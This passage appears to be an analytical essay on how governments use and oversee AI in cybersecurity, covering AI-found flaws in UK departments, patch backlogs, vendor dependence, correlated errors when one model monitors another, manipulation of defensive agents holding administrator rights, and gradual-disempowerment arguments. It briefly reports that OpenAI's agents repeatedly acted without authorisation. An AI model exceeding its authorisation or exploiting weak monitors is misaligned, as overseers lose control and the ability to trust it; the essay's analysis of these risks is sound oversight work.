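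By December the total had risen to 1,352 flaws across 18 departments, which two pilot programmes had found and helped to fix, according to parliamentary documents cited by Moise (2026) in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* quotes a government spokesperson who said that departments had fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

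This is a real, low-cost achievement, but the figures come from the government that ran the pilots, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. There also seems to be no independent measurement of whether AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers.

The number of flaws a defender has fixed doesn't show whether it is keeping up with attackers. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 64% chance of getting in. Now suppose both sides get AI. The defender finds and fixes 16 of the flaws, but the attacker's chance of finding each of the remaining four rises to 30%. The attacker's chance of getting in is now 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), so the defender is worse off despite fixing 80% of its flaws. If it had fixed 19 of them, the chance would have fallen to 30%.

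The defender does have some advantages. It can read its own code and search it for flaws before anyone else has access. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first will remove many of those the attacker would have found.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. The organisers of the British hackathons warned that AI agents produce possible flaws faster than people can check them. If a tool finds 100 a week and staff can check 40, the backlog after a year is more than 3,000. Jason Truppi, a former FBI agent who founded a technology company, makes a similar point about American agencies in FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*. He adds that these agencies often run old systems, which AI tools are now searching for weaknesses.

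Meanwhile, attackers need less time. In 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* estimated that the time between a flaw being published and attackers exploiting it had already fallen to days, and that AI would shorten it further. The American agency that CISA tested took more than two weeks to install one security update. NCSC also expected a growing gap between organisations that keep up and those that don't. Good average progress may therefore not be enough, because an agent can move on to an organisation that has fallen behind.

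Australian officials doubt that agencies need the best AI. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* says advanced AI makes known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous, creating a "vulnerability storm". According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the advisory tells agencies they can stay protected without the most advanced models if they get the basics right. The NCSC's account of recent attacks supports this. The AI-assisted attacks it saw after September 2026 were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. The advice is less convincing for previously unknown flaws, such as some of those found at the British hackathons.

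ASD (2026) warns that badly designed defensive AI can also give attackers a new way in, for example if it has too much access or acts automatically on information from an untrusted source. If an agency gives an AI agent administrator rights so that it can install updates overnight, an attacker who manipulates the agent may be able to use those rights too.

### Borrowing tools from the companies you oversee

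Overseers mostly get their best AI from the companies they oversee. After the British hackathons, American export controls on Anthropic's newest models put the British government's access to them in doubt. A regulator that needs a company's model for its daily work may also hesitate to order the company to withdraw it.

This dependence is less serious for some tasks. The hackathon organisers found that many leading and slightly older models were similarly good at searching code when the process was well designed, and that the results still depended on human expertise. Open models would also help, as one did at Hugging Face.

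A more basic difficulty arises when one AI system checks another's behaviour, because two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The checker may then approve errors it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. By contrast, a defender searching for flaws benefits from being similar to the attacker.

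A second monitor helps little if it is a copy of the first. An overseer could use models from different developers, but these may also make similar mistakes if they were trained in similar ways. Simpler checks, such as a limit on what an agent can access, don't have this problem.

### Would an institution run by AI still serve people?

Even if these difficulties are solved, agencies that hand more and more of their work to AI might become better at their tasks but less likely to do them for people's benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

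They start by explaining why governments and economies serve people. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another, they argue, is that these systems can't run without people. A government needs workers to pay taxes and officials to carry out its orders. Companies need staff, and customers who earn enough to buy things. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

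If AI does most of the work, this second source of influence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The first source may weaken too, because a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push everyone in this direction. A company that keeps people in charge of each decision would lose business to one that doesn't, and rich AI companies could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

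They also warn that if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer will train for it, which makes the takeover more likely. A country that stopped training security analysts for this reason might have nobody left who could check the AI analysts' work.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a mainly theoretical argument. They say its central mechanism is hard to see because societies have always depended on people's work. Countries with large oil revenues are perhaps the closest comparison. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. However, Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still depends on Norwegians' work.

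In a 2025 online comment, Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. A person with a loyal and capable AI system could ask it to manage her savings, explain a new law or warn her that she was losing influence. Greenblatt was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

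Kulveit and colleagues deny that loyal AI systems would be enough to preserve human influence, because competition would still punish anyone who slowed down to protect it. The argument that loyal systems would be enough seems strong for people who own property that the law still protects. It is weaker for someone whose only asset was her labour, because a loyal adviser would have little to bargain with on her behalf. The argument also assumes that AI systems are loyal, which is still far from true. In 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly did things that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

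### Is this challenge permanent?

In an online debate about whether AI safety is a "neverending institutional challenge", a critic of the phrase argued that AI systems vastly more competent than people would transform institutions, if people could control those systems or give them good aims. The critic thought that most coordination problems can be solved by being smarter. On this view, the challenge would last a few decades at most, until people hand control to a more capable successor, and much of the work of making that handover go well would be technical.

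The defender of the phrase suspected that this view assumes ordinary institutions will inevitably lose control to a small group, or that they should. He thought that unlikely, and warned that people could easily use the idea to justify harmful actions. The critic denied assuming this, and said that democracy and the internet had already changed how governments work. The critic cared about whether institutions make good decisions, not whether the present ones survive.

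Greater intelligence would help where people fail to coordinate because they don't know what to do, but it seems too optimistic to say it would solve most coordination problems. Muehlhauser's acquaintances all agreed on a better organ donation policy and still expected governments not to adopt it. Rival governments can also understand each other perfectly and want different things. A very capable adviser might find a deal that both sides prefer over conflict, but each would still have to trust the other to keep it.

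The two sides disagree less about the next few years. Even if the challenge ends within decades, present institutions will have to oversee the systems that are supposed to replace them before those systems can help much.
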